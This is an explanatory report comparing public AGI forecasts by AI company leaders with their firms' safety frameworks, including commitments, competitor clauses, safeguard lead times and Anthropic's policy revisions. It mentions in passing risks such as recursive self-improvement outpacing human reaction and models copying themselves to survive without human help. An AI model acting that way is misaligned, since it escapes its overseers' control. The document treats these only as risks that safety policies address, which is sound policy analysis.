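# AI Lab Leaders' Timelines and Their Companies' Safety Commitments

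## What are AI timelines and safety commitments, and how can they be compared?

An AI timeline is a prediction of when AI will reach some level of capability, given as a date, a range of years or a probability. The heads of the leading AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, often give timelines in public. Their companies also publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how each company will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, such as the risk that a model helps someone build biological weapons. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

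A leader's forecast can conflict with the company's safety policy. Suppose a chief executive expects AI that outperforms the best scientists within two years, but the company needs three years to build the security it has promised for such AI. Then either the forecast is wrong, the company holds the AI back for a year, or it breaks its promise. Whether any company is in that position depends on exactly what its leader is forecasting and on how its promises deal with timing.

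### What the forecasts are about

Most timelines concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. The term still has no agreed meaning. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

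Google DeepMind researchers have used more than one standard for AGI. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) planned for AI that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Eleven months later, Burnell and colleagues wrote of a system with all human cognitive capabilities. They proposed scoring AI on ten faculties, from perception to social cognition, against a sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system could pass the median person on all ten well before it reached the 99th percentile on all ten, and someone could reasonably call it AGI at either point.

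Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", and his definition is longer and in places stricter. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to do anything a person can do through a computer, and able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. It also runs as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. That last condition depends on the supply of chips as much as on the model's intelligence. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, though the difference between it and powerful AI is small. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental barrier that would stop AI at the human level, but they leave the new risks of superintelligence for later work.

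Some leaders forecast a narrower milestone, automated AI research, in which AI systems do most or all of the work of developing new AI. This milestone matters because it could start recursive self-improvement, where AI builds better AI, which then builds even better AI. Shah and colleagues think such a loop would leave "very little calendar time in which to notice and react to issues".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines this milestone unusually precisely. Anthropic will count the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation. The doubling compounds, so if a normal year brings a 9-fold gain in effective scale (computing power multiplied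 by algorithmic efficiency), a doubled year brings an 81-fold gain, not an 18-fold one. In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools speed up the research but the overall pace of progress is flat or falling.

Two leaders can name different years without disagreeing. If one says 2027 and the other 2030, the first may mean AI that does the work of an AI laboratory, and the second AI that does most paid work of every kind. They may also be reporting different degrees of confidence. In one sentence of his essay, Amodei sees a "decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and a "very strong chance" in the next few. A journalist who quoted only the first half of that sentence would report a different timeline from one who quoted only the second.

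### The parts of a safety framework

Anthropic's safety framework starts from capability thresholds, which describe levels of AI ability that call for stronger safeguards. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate science background make and use chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's framework has two tiers. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model that reaches "High" capability, and also during development if the model reaches "Critical".

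Someone then has to test whether a model has reached the threshold, and this step has turned out to be the weakest. Looking back on two and a half years of its policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them is not strong evidence that the risk is high. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, argues that OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement lacks an operational definition of a "generational" improvement in its models, so nobody outside the company could say when one had happened.

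The next step is to put safeguards in place, including filters that block dangerous requests and security that protects a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Someone then decides whether the safeguards are good enough. At Anthropic, this is the job of the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say in who sits on the board. The board and the Trust must approve the decision only when it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI creates the risk anyway.

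The last element is the amendment clause, which matters because a promise to act at a threshold holds only as long as the company keeps that threshold. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

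METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its own. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. All twelve companies described safeguards for deployment and provided for changing the policy later. Only nine set capability thresholds, and only eight gave conditions under which they would halt development.

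### Where the frameworks came from

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind had one by mid-2024. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, gave it its usual name, "if-then commitments", in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, the company must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay deployment or development if it needs time to add them.

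This form is attractive because people who disagree about timelines can sign the same text. Those who expect dangerous AI soon will expect the safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away or will never come will expect to pay for little beyond some testing.

Karnofsky acknowledged that he did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He also warned that if extremely dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, no one should assume that if-then commitments would be mature enough to contain them. People can sign an if-then commitment without agreeing on when such capabilities will arrive, but the commitment is harder to keep if they arrive early.

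The idea became an international pledge on May 21, 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, if it had not already done so. The UK government's AI Security Institute dates that summit to February 2025. Each company also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds.

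The Seoul text contains two kinds of promise, and the first is much easier to check. Ten of the sixteen original signatories appear on METR's list from December 2025, ten months after the deadline. The other six, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, do not. Nobody can check the promise not to develop a model in the same way, because each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether the remaining risk is too high.

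### How time enters a commitment

The Seoul deadline is a dated commitment, meaning a promise or goal with a calendar date. Short timelines threaten this kind of commitment most directly, because the date does not change if AI arrives early. Companies also differ in how binding they make their dates. Anthropic now publishes a safety roadmap with target dates but calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, so missing one would embarrass the company but not break its policy.

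A capability trigger behaves in the opposite way. If AI comes sooner, the obligation comes sooner. In its purest form the trigger contains no forecast, only a description of what a model can do, but several real triggers are impure:

- In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious and "value-aligned" project that came close to AGI first. It suggested as a typical trigger "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".
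- Under its 2023 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had to tighten security once its models had reached a "high" level of risk or once it forecast that they would, as a note in the Carnegie Endowment paper records.
- Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if the company observes doubled progress or merely expects it.

Where the trigger has a forecast inside it, a leader's public timeline is evidence about whether the company already owes something.

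Review intervals are less conspicuous. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. The company finished one round three days late and then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed and poorer testing, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The 2024 version of the policy also required new tests after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, even if six months had not passed. Anthropic must now publish a general report on its risks every three to six months, along with separate analyses of certain new models. A fixed interval becomes looser as progress speeds up, because if the pace doubles, six months between reports covers as much change as a year did before.

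Other promises involve waiting. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had the Critical level of hacking ability. The company paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. The pause had no set length and would end when the controls were in place. Such pauses normally work this way, so how much a company sacrifices by keeping its promise depends on how long the safeguards take to build. A company that believes transformative AI is a year away, with rivals close behind, will find a six-month wait a far greater sacrifice than one that expects a decade of slow progress.

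This is why companies write competitor clauses, which make a commitment depend on what rivals do. Karnofsky proposed an early version, an "escape clause" for when a less careful developer is about to take the lead. In April 2025 OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one, as Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic, by contrast, commits to delaying under two conditions. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all such competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay as needed to match them. Short timelines probably make the first condition rare, because when several companies all expect the same capability within a year or two, none can easily be sure that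 it is alone in the lead.

### Why a trigger still needs a forecast

The trigger in an if-then commitment is valid whatever anyone believes about dates, but the company can still fail to be ready when the trigger is reached, because safeguards have a lead time, the time needed to build them. Similarly, a town can promise to close its flood gates when the river reaches four metres without predicting the next flood. But if the town has no gates yet and they take eighteen months to build, it needs to estimate when a flood might come.

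Anthropic's record gives a rough idea of how long safeguards take to put in place. The company defined a stricter tier of safeguards, called ASL-3, in September 2023, was still building them in October 2024, and activated them in May 2025, twenty months after defining them. This is a loose guide to the lead time, since Anthropic did not need the safeguards until it had a model that required them, and a company in a hurry might have moved faster. Harder safeguards will take longer. Anthropic quotes the research organisation RAND, which considers the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. Tests also take time. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to learn whether its models help people do dangerous biology, and found that such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the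 time they finish.

A company's readiness to meet a safety commitment depends on somebody's timeline, even when the commitment doesn't mention one. The people who write the frameworks know this. Karnofsky imagined a company that expects a dangerous capability in N years and staffs its security team accordingly. Shah and colleagues write that developers can prepare safeguards on a schedule based on forecasts of when a model will reach the threshold.

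A small calculation shows how much the timeline matters. It is only an illustration and comes from none of the companies. Suppose that a capability has the same chance of arriving in every month, and that the median wait is m months, so that it is as likely as not to have arrived by then. The chance that it has still not arrived halves with every m months that pass, so after t months it is 2^(−t/m). If a safeguard will be ready in t months, the chance that the capability gets there first is

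1 − 2^(−t/m)

| Median wait for the capability | Safeguard ready in 6 months | In 18 months | In 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 29% | 65% | 82% |
| 24 months | 16% | 41% | 58% |
| 84 months | 5% | 14% | 22% |

An eighteen-month project is fairly likely to finish before the capability arrives if the capability is expected in seven years, but has close to even odds if it is expected in two. By the same formula, a company that wants a 90% chance of being ready first has about thirteen months if its median is seven years, and less than four months if its median is two. The same forecast can also be reported as very different dates, depending on which probability is quoted. With a median of 24 months, the capability has a 25% chance of arriving within ten months and a 90% chance within about 80.

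The model is crude because it makes next month at least as likely an arrival date as any later month, while most people who say "two years" think next month very unlikely. Someone who was sure that the capability would arrive between month 20 and month 28 could have the same 24-month median, but would put the chance of arrival at zero before month 18 and 100% before month 30. The formula gives 41% and 58%.

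The calculation also treats the safeguard's date as certain, though engineering projects get delayed. It assumes the two dates are independent, but they probably are not, because AI that speeds up AI research may also speed up safety work. The company also partly controls m, because it decides when to train its next model.

A leader's median date for AGI is a poor guide to when a model will reach a particular threshold, because a model may be able to help with weapons long before it can do most paid work. The formula gives the chance that a company's model will arrive before its safeguards are ready. This differs from the chance of a broken promise, because the company can still keep its word by stopping until the safeguards are ready.

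### The possible findings, and what would show them

When a forecast and a commitment concern the same capability, the forecast may be consistent with the commitment, strengthen it, undercut it, or have no bearing on it. These relationships can overlap, and different parts of one company's policy may relate to the forecast in different ways.

Consistency depends mostly on whether the company's safeguards, given a realistic lead time, will be ready before the date its leader gives, or whether the company has a credible way to wait. Readers can judge this from published schedules, staffing and records of past delays. A trigger in a policy is not enough to show consistency, for the reasons above.

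Showing that a short timeline strengthened a commitment requires evidence of a new obligation, an earlier deadline or a larger budget, and evidence that the forecast was the reason. Shah and colleagues provide the second kind. They find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, and they say this is why they favour "anytime" safeguards, which developers could add quickly to today's training methods. They note that other approaches might offer stronger guarantees but may not be ready in time, so the short timeline brought urgency but also a preference for methods with "rough edges".

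A timeline can undercut a safety commitment that stays unchanged, if the safeguard is due after the AI is expected to arrive. A company that feels short of time can also revise the commitment by dropping a requirement, postponing it or making it depend on competitors. The first case can be identified by comparing dates. The second is harder to establish because it concerns motive, and the best evidence would be earlier drafts, testimony from staff or the company's own explanation.

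A commitment may also be unrelated to any timeline, in that the company would have written the same text if its chief executive had expected AGI ten years later. The two are probably unrelated if a leader's dates move by several years while the policy stays the same, or if the policy changes for other reasons, such as a new law.

The order of events alone proves little about whether a belief in short timelines led a company to loosen its safety policy. Amodei published his essay in January 2026, and on February 24 Anthropic replaced its policy with one that no longer committed it to meeting the hardest requirements regardless of what rivals did. Anthropic gave three reasons for the change, none of which was a forecast of when powerful AI would arrive: the ambiguity of its tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone.

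The stated reasons may be incomplete, and the first involves timelines too, since tests stay ambiguous partly because new models arrive before the studies end. Fast progress could also have caused both the forecast and the rewrite, without either causing the other. Comparing companies helps somewhat. Ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI had tied part of its policy to what rivals release, so competition may explain Anthropic's change at least as well as Amodei's forecast does.

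## When do lab leaders expect advanced AI, and how have their dates held up?

In their latest dated forecasts, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Elon Musk all put the arrival of AI at or above human level between 2026 and 2029. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, talk as if AGI has more or less arrived. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said only that superintelligence is "in sight". Koray Kavukcuoglu had taken over Google DeepMind by November 29, when The News International published *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He talks about AI already helping to build better AI rather than naming a year for AGI.

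The table gives their main statements. Years in brackets count forward from the date of the statement.

| Leader | When and where | Capability | Date or probability | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Aug 2023, podcast | Seems like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation | Two or three years (2025–26) | "Could" |
| | Oct 2024, essay | Powerful AI | As early as 2026 | Could take much longer |
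| | Jan 2025, Davos | Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | Two to three years (2027–28) | Not sure of the exact year |
| | Mar 2025, Anthropic's submission to the US government | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "Expect" |
| | Jan 2026, essay | Powerful AI | One to two years (2027–28); next few years | "Decent chance"; "very strong chance" |
| | Jan 2026, Davos | Most or all of a software engineer's work | Six to 12 months | "Might"; "I don't know" |
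| | 2026, policy essay | Powerful AI | A year or two | "Likely", if scaling laws continue |
| Altman | Sept 2024, essay | Superintelligence | A few thousand days | "Possible"; may take longer |
| | Sept 2025, interview | Models that do things people cannot | By 2030 | "Very surprised" if not |
| | Oct 2025, livestream | AI research "intern"; full AI researcher | Sept 2026; Mar 2028 | A goal that OpenAI may fail to reach |
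| | Dec 2025, podcast | AGI | Already "went whooshing by" | "Kind of" |
| | Dec 2026, podcast | The singularity | "On the eve" | No date |
| Hassabis | May 2023, conference | Human-level AI | A few years | Maybe within a decade |
| | Jan 2025, interview | AGI | Three to five years (2028–30) | "Probably" |
| | Jan 2026, Davos | All human cognitive capabilities | 50% by the end of the decade | One or two ingredients may be missing |
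| | June 2026, interviews | AGI | About 2030 | Plus or minus a year |
| | Oct 2026, interview | AGI | Two to three years (2028–29) | Still revising |
| Legg | 2011, online interview | Human-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 | If no catastrophe halts progress |
| | Dec 2025, podcast | "Minimal" AGI, able to do the thinking people typically can | 50% by 2028 | The probability itself |
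| Kavukcuoglu | Nov 2026, interview | AI that helps to build its successors | Already a major factor | No date for AGI |
| Musk | Apr 2024, interview | Smarter than the smartest human | 2025, or within two years | "Probably" |
| | Jan 2026, Davos | Smarter than any human | End of 2026, no later than 2027 | "Might" |
| Zuckerberg | Jan 2025, podcast | Codes like a mid-level engineer | 2025 | "Probably" |
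| | July 2025, open letter | Superintelligence | "Now in sight" | No date |

### What gets lost in the retelling

Many people see these forecasts only in news reports, which tend to drop the hedges. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reported that Amodei told a Davos audience AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. In the World Economic Forum's transcript of his joint session with Hassabis, Amodei made the weaker claim that "we might be six to 12 months away" from a model doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do. If AI does most but not all of that work by January 2027, the forecast in the transcript will have come true, but the one in the news report will have failed.

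In a single sentence of his October 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, quoted only the first part. Publication dates can mislead too. Altman gave his 2030 forecast to the German newspaper Die Welt in September 2025. Fortune reissued its story about the forecast nine months later as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, so a reader in June 2026 could easily have thought the forecast was new.

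Individual leaders are not always consistent. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis stood by his 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, but Kahn also quotes him as saying "five to 10 years", which means 2031 to 2036. The year 2030 is the middle of his range in the first statement but roughly the earliest date in the second. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'*, notes that outlets disagree about what Hassabis had said earlier in the year and calls the exact trajectory disputed.

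### Forecasts, targets and warnings

Some of the statements in the table are targets or warnings rather than forecasts. A forecast is about what will happen, and a target is about what a company intends to build. A warning is about what could happen, and is usually given in the hope that someone will prevent it.

OpenAI's dates for automated research are targets. In October 2025 Altman said that the company aimed to have an AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that it might totally fail. OpenAI could miss these targets because it moved staff or chips to other work, so a miss would not show that Altman had misjudged the technology. But targets may matter more than forecasts for judging safety commitments, because a company that plans to have an automated researcher by March 2028 should have the safeguards ready by then, even if its chief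 executive privately expects a delay.

In his best-known statement about jobs, Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. InternetUA's *AGI може з’явитися до 2030 року* (2026), a Ukrainian news story, kept both "could" and "entry-level", but in Kahn's account of Davos, half of all white-collar jobs would disappear within five years. Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he talks about job losses to give policymakers and companies the best chance to adapt. If they adapt and the jobs survive, the warning will have worked, though anyone who scored it as a forecast would mark it wrong.

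According to Kanchwala, Hassabis told a summit in Dublin in October 2026 that the industry was heading for a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raised their safety standards. In his latest remarks, on a podcast released on December 6, 2026, Altman said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", the point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control it. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he also doubted a company could start full recursive self-improvement without something going wrong, and that he called for limits on its speed and extent.

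Spending plans are an even weaker guide to leaders' timelines. On an earnings call in October 2025, Zuckerberg said that people disagree about when superintelligence will come and that Meta would build computing capacity early to prepare for the most optimistic case. A company can reasonably prepare for an outcome its leader thinks is unlikely, so Meta's budget does not reveal Zuckerberg's timeline.

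### Why Amodei and Hassabis gave different dates

At Davos, Amodei and Hassabis explained what their dates depend on. Amodei expects a loop in which models become good at coding and AI research, companies use them to build the next generation, and that generation speeds up the work again. He said some of his engineers no longer write code and only edit what the model writes. He acknowledged that AI cannot speed up every part of the loop, because making chips and training models take time. He could see the process taking a few years, but found it "very hard" to see how it could take longer.

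Hassabis replied that coding and mathematics are easier to automate than other work because a computer can check the answer. In chemistry or physics, someone may have to run an experiment, which is slow. He also thought AI could not yet come up with a good question or theory, and he was unsure whether AI could complete the loop without a person. Kahn reports that in a later talk that week, Hassabis listed other gaps: learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning.

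So the disagreement was mostly about whether progress in coding would lead to progress in the rest of AI research, and by the autumn there was some evidence that it had begun to. In an interview published on November 29, 2026, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in his lab's growing capabilities. The News International describes this as AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. That supports Amodei's view that the loop speeds up progress, but it doesn't settle Hassabis's question, because scientists are still involved in the work.

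Hassabis shortened his AGI timeline over the same months. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026) traces the change in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*. In April he saw a very good chance of AGI within five years and named computing power as the biggest bottleneck. In June, at Stanford, he said three to five years. In the transcript of that conversation published by McDowell (2026), he says people will look back and see they were "standing in the foothills of the singularity". In October he told the Wall Street Journal two to three years.

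### How much AI improved between 2025 and late 2026

The best available measure is METR's time horizon. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they take people.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. On November 20, 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours, a little over three working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, compared with its early 2025 estimate of about seven months. At the earlier rate, the horizon would have grown to only about seven hours by November 2026.

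Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, can work alone for days or weeks, and models have reached days by METR's measure. If their time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will pass 80 hours, or two working weeks, around May 2027. That is close to Anthropic's date of "late 2026 or early 2027", which is a reason to take that date seriously.

A time horizon covers only part of that definition. A model that fails half the time on three-day tasks still needs someone to check its work. Most of METR's tasks are in software, which Hassabis singled out as easier to automate, although METR found models improving on tasks that are hard to score too. METR doesn't measure whether a model has Nobel-level breadth or can run as millions of fast copies.

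### The forecasts that have come due

Amodei's 2023 forecast came true. He had said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that within two or three years a model could seem like a generally well-educated person to someone who talked to it for an hour or so. In early 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a model at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a human character, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. These conversations were much shorter than the hour Amodei described, but models have improved a great deal since. Sounding educated was also the least demanding capability in the table, because models can do it long before they can do an educated person's job.

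One of Altman's predictions has also held up. In June 2025 he wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that can figure out novel insights. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that the model helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers.

Forecasts about coding were right about the direction but sometimes too early. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. More than a year later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that AI was writing "most of the code at major AI companies". That is short of essentially all code, and AI companies adopt these tools sooner than other firms, so he missed his dates. Zuckerberg's claim about a mid-level engineer is harder to judge.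 By January 2026 models could do much of a mid-level engineer's coding, but the job also includes deciding what to build, and Zuckerberg did not say whether he was counting that.

Amodei's Davos forecast about AI doing "most" or "all" of software engineers' work has a few weeks left. METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks, so it is now plausible that AI can do "most" of the work, at least in companies that have reorganised around AI. The evidence that it can do "all" of the work is much weaker.

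Musk's earlier dates have clearly failed. In July 2020 he told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In April 2024 he said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably come the next year, or within two years. These misses don't depend on a disputed definition, because in January 2026 Musk himself was still predicting that AI would become smarter than any human at the end of 2026, which is now weeks away, or in 2027.

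Anthropic told the US government to expect powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, a period that has only just begun. Amodei, its chief executive, has since moved towards the end of that period or past it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which he wrote after early 2026, he expects powerful AI if the scaling laws (the observed regularities by which models improve as computing power grows) hold for "only a year or two longer", which suggests 2027 or 2028. In November 2026 Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. The company could still turn out to be right about early 2027.

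Some of the best-known statements cannot be scored. The headline of Bove (2023), *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*, gives Hassabis's shorter estimate, but Hassabis also said "maybe within a decade", so his forecast cannot be proven wrong before 2033. Legg's 10% chance by 2018 is just as hard to judge, because events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times in ten.

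OpenAI's statements about AGI are the vaguest. In December 2025 Altman said that AGI "kind of went whooshing by" without changing the world much so far, and proposed defining superintelligence instead. Nine months later, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and thought "it might be about this model", according to Fried. If Altman was right, AGI had arrived well before that model. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes that remark from a press report and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

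OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, discusses the Astra launch alongside that definition. A year before the launch, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, Altman said he could "easily imagine" AI doing 30% to 40% of the tasks in today's economy in the not very distant future. His measure differs somewhat from the Charter's, because AI could outperform people at a task for years before employers hand it over. OpenAI could have tested Astra against a broad sample of paid work and published the share on which it beat people. Without such a result, readers can't check the claim "Welcome to the AGI era".

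The September 2026 target for an AI research intern has the same problem. OpenAI described the intern loosely, as something that would meaningfully speed up its researchers. Fried reports that Astra was the first model for which OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising the training, so the company can make a fair case that it has such an intern. But it set no test in advance that could have shown that it didn't. Altman's newest promise is no more precise. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports his prediction that the company's next class of models will be smarter than anything else people know of.

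The sceptics' record is mixed too. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that a model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within a year, GPT-4 could answer a question about this correctly. Barfield cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which more than three-quarters of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The leading companies have since added new approaches, such as training models to reason through long problems, so the respondents' judgement and Amodei's dates could both be correct.

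### Is AGI always two or three years away?

Critics often say that AI leaders' predicted dates for advanced AI keep receding. One way to test this is to compare two forecasts by the same person. The slip rate is the number of months the predicted date moved later, divided by the number of months between the forecasts. A rate of 0 means the date didn't change. A rate of 1 means the event stayed just as far away as before, as the critics claim. A negative rate means the date moved earlier.

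| Leader | Forecasts compared | Months between | Date moved | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Apr 2024 and Jan 2026, latest year or month given | 21 | 20 months later | 0.95 |
| Hassabis | Jan 2025 and Oct 2026, middle of range | 21 | 3 months later | 0.14 |
| Amodei | Jan 2025 and Jan 2026, middle of range | 12 | Did not move | 0 |
| Legg | 2011 and Dec 2025, even odds | About 174 | Did not move | 0 |
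| Altman | Sept 2024 and Sept 2025, superintelligence | 12 | At least 30 months earlier | −2.5 |

The charge fits Musk almost perfectly, but not Legg. He gave even odds of advanced AI by 2028 when hardly anyone in the field took such dates seriously, and he has kept that estimate since.

Amodei said "two or three years" in August 2023 and "two to three years" in January 2025, but about different levels of capability. The first forecast was for a model that could pass as educated in conversation, and the second was for one better than almost all humans at almost all tasks, so the similar wording doesn't show that his date slipped. By January 2026 his range was one to two years, which covers the same dates as his January 2025 forecast. The result depends on the starting point, though. Measured from Anthropic's March 2025 submission, the middle of the range had moved about six months later by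 January 2026, a slip rate of about 0.6.

Hassabis's October forecast, late 2028 to late 2029, is much earlier than his June forecast. But it falls within the range he gave in January 2025, when he said three to five years, or 2028 to 2030. In between, he had lengthened his estimate to "five to 10 years", so much of the change in 2026 was a return to his earlier view.

Altman's rate is the least reliable because it assumes that "a few thousand days" means only 2,000, a period that would end in March 2030. In September 2025 he told Die Welt that "in another couple of years" AI could plausibly make scientific discoveries that people cannot make on their own, and that this would start to feel like superintelligence. His date moved closer, but he may also have used a weaker standard for superintelligence.

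The leaders' dates also tend to move together. Hassabis's estimate went from "as soon as 10 years" in autumn 2024 to three to five years by January 2025. Over the same winter, Altman went from saying that progress was continuing to saying that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Between these statements, in December 2024, OpenAI published strong results from o3, a model trained to reason step by step. Because the leaders were reacting to the same news, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached a date independently.

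Even a date that does recede is not proof of bad forecasting. In the simple model from the previous section, the capability is equally likely to arrive in any month, so someone whose median wait is two years will honestly keep saying "two years" until it arrives. If that median is right, there is still a 35% chance that the capability will not have arrived after three years, and a 12.5% chance after six. By this reckoning, the three years since Amodei's first forecast are too short to discredit him. Musk's record is harder to attribute to bad luck, because he has been naming dates for more than six years and each forecast presented arrival within the stated period as probable.

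## How did Anthropic's expectation of early powerful AI shape its Responsible Scaling Policy?

Anthropic's belief that dangerous AI was close probably strengthened its policy at first and weakened it later. In 2023 the company thought it might need its next tier of safeguards within a year or two, and it had them in place twenty months later. By early 2026 its leaders thought AI could soon reach thresholds for which the company had promised security that nobody could build quickly. Keeping that promise might have meant stopping for years, and Anthropic withdrew it. Its official explanation, though, is mostly about competition, politics and unreliable tests.

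The table lists the nine versions up to July 2026, with the main change in each and the reason Anthropic gave.

| Version | Date | Main change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Sept 19, 2023 | Promises to pause if safeguards are not ready | New policy |
| 2.0 | Oct 15, 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three | Frequent tests crowded out thorough ones |
| 2.1 | Mar 31, 2025 | Drops the promise to define the next safety level in advance | Thresholds do not come in neat levels |
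| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Narrows the security standard | Theft by staff adds little to the risks in question |
| 3.0 | Feb 24, 2026 | Ends the unilateral commitment to pause | One company cannot keep the world safe alone |
| 3.1 | Apr 2, 2026 | States that Anthropic may pause anyway | Clarification |
| 3.2 | Apr 29, 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews | None given |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revises the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | Closer match to the threat |
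| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Revises the threshold for automated AI research | Hard to define in practice |

### The original promise to pause

Version 1.0 sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The models of 2023 needed ASL-2 safeguards. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build models grew faster than its ability to meet these standards. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, called this perhaps the most notable part of a policy the company was adopting unilaterally.

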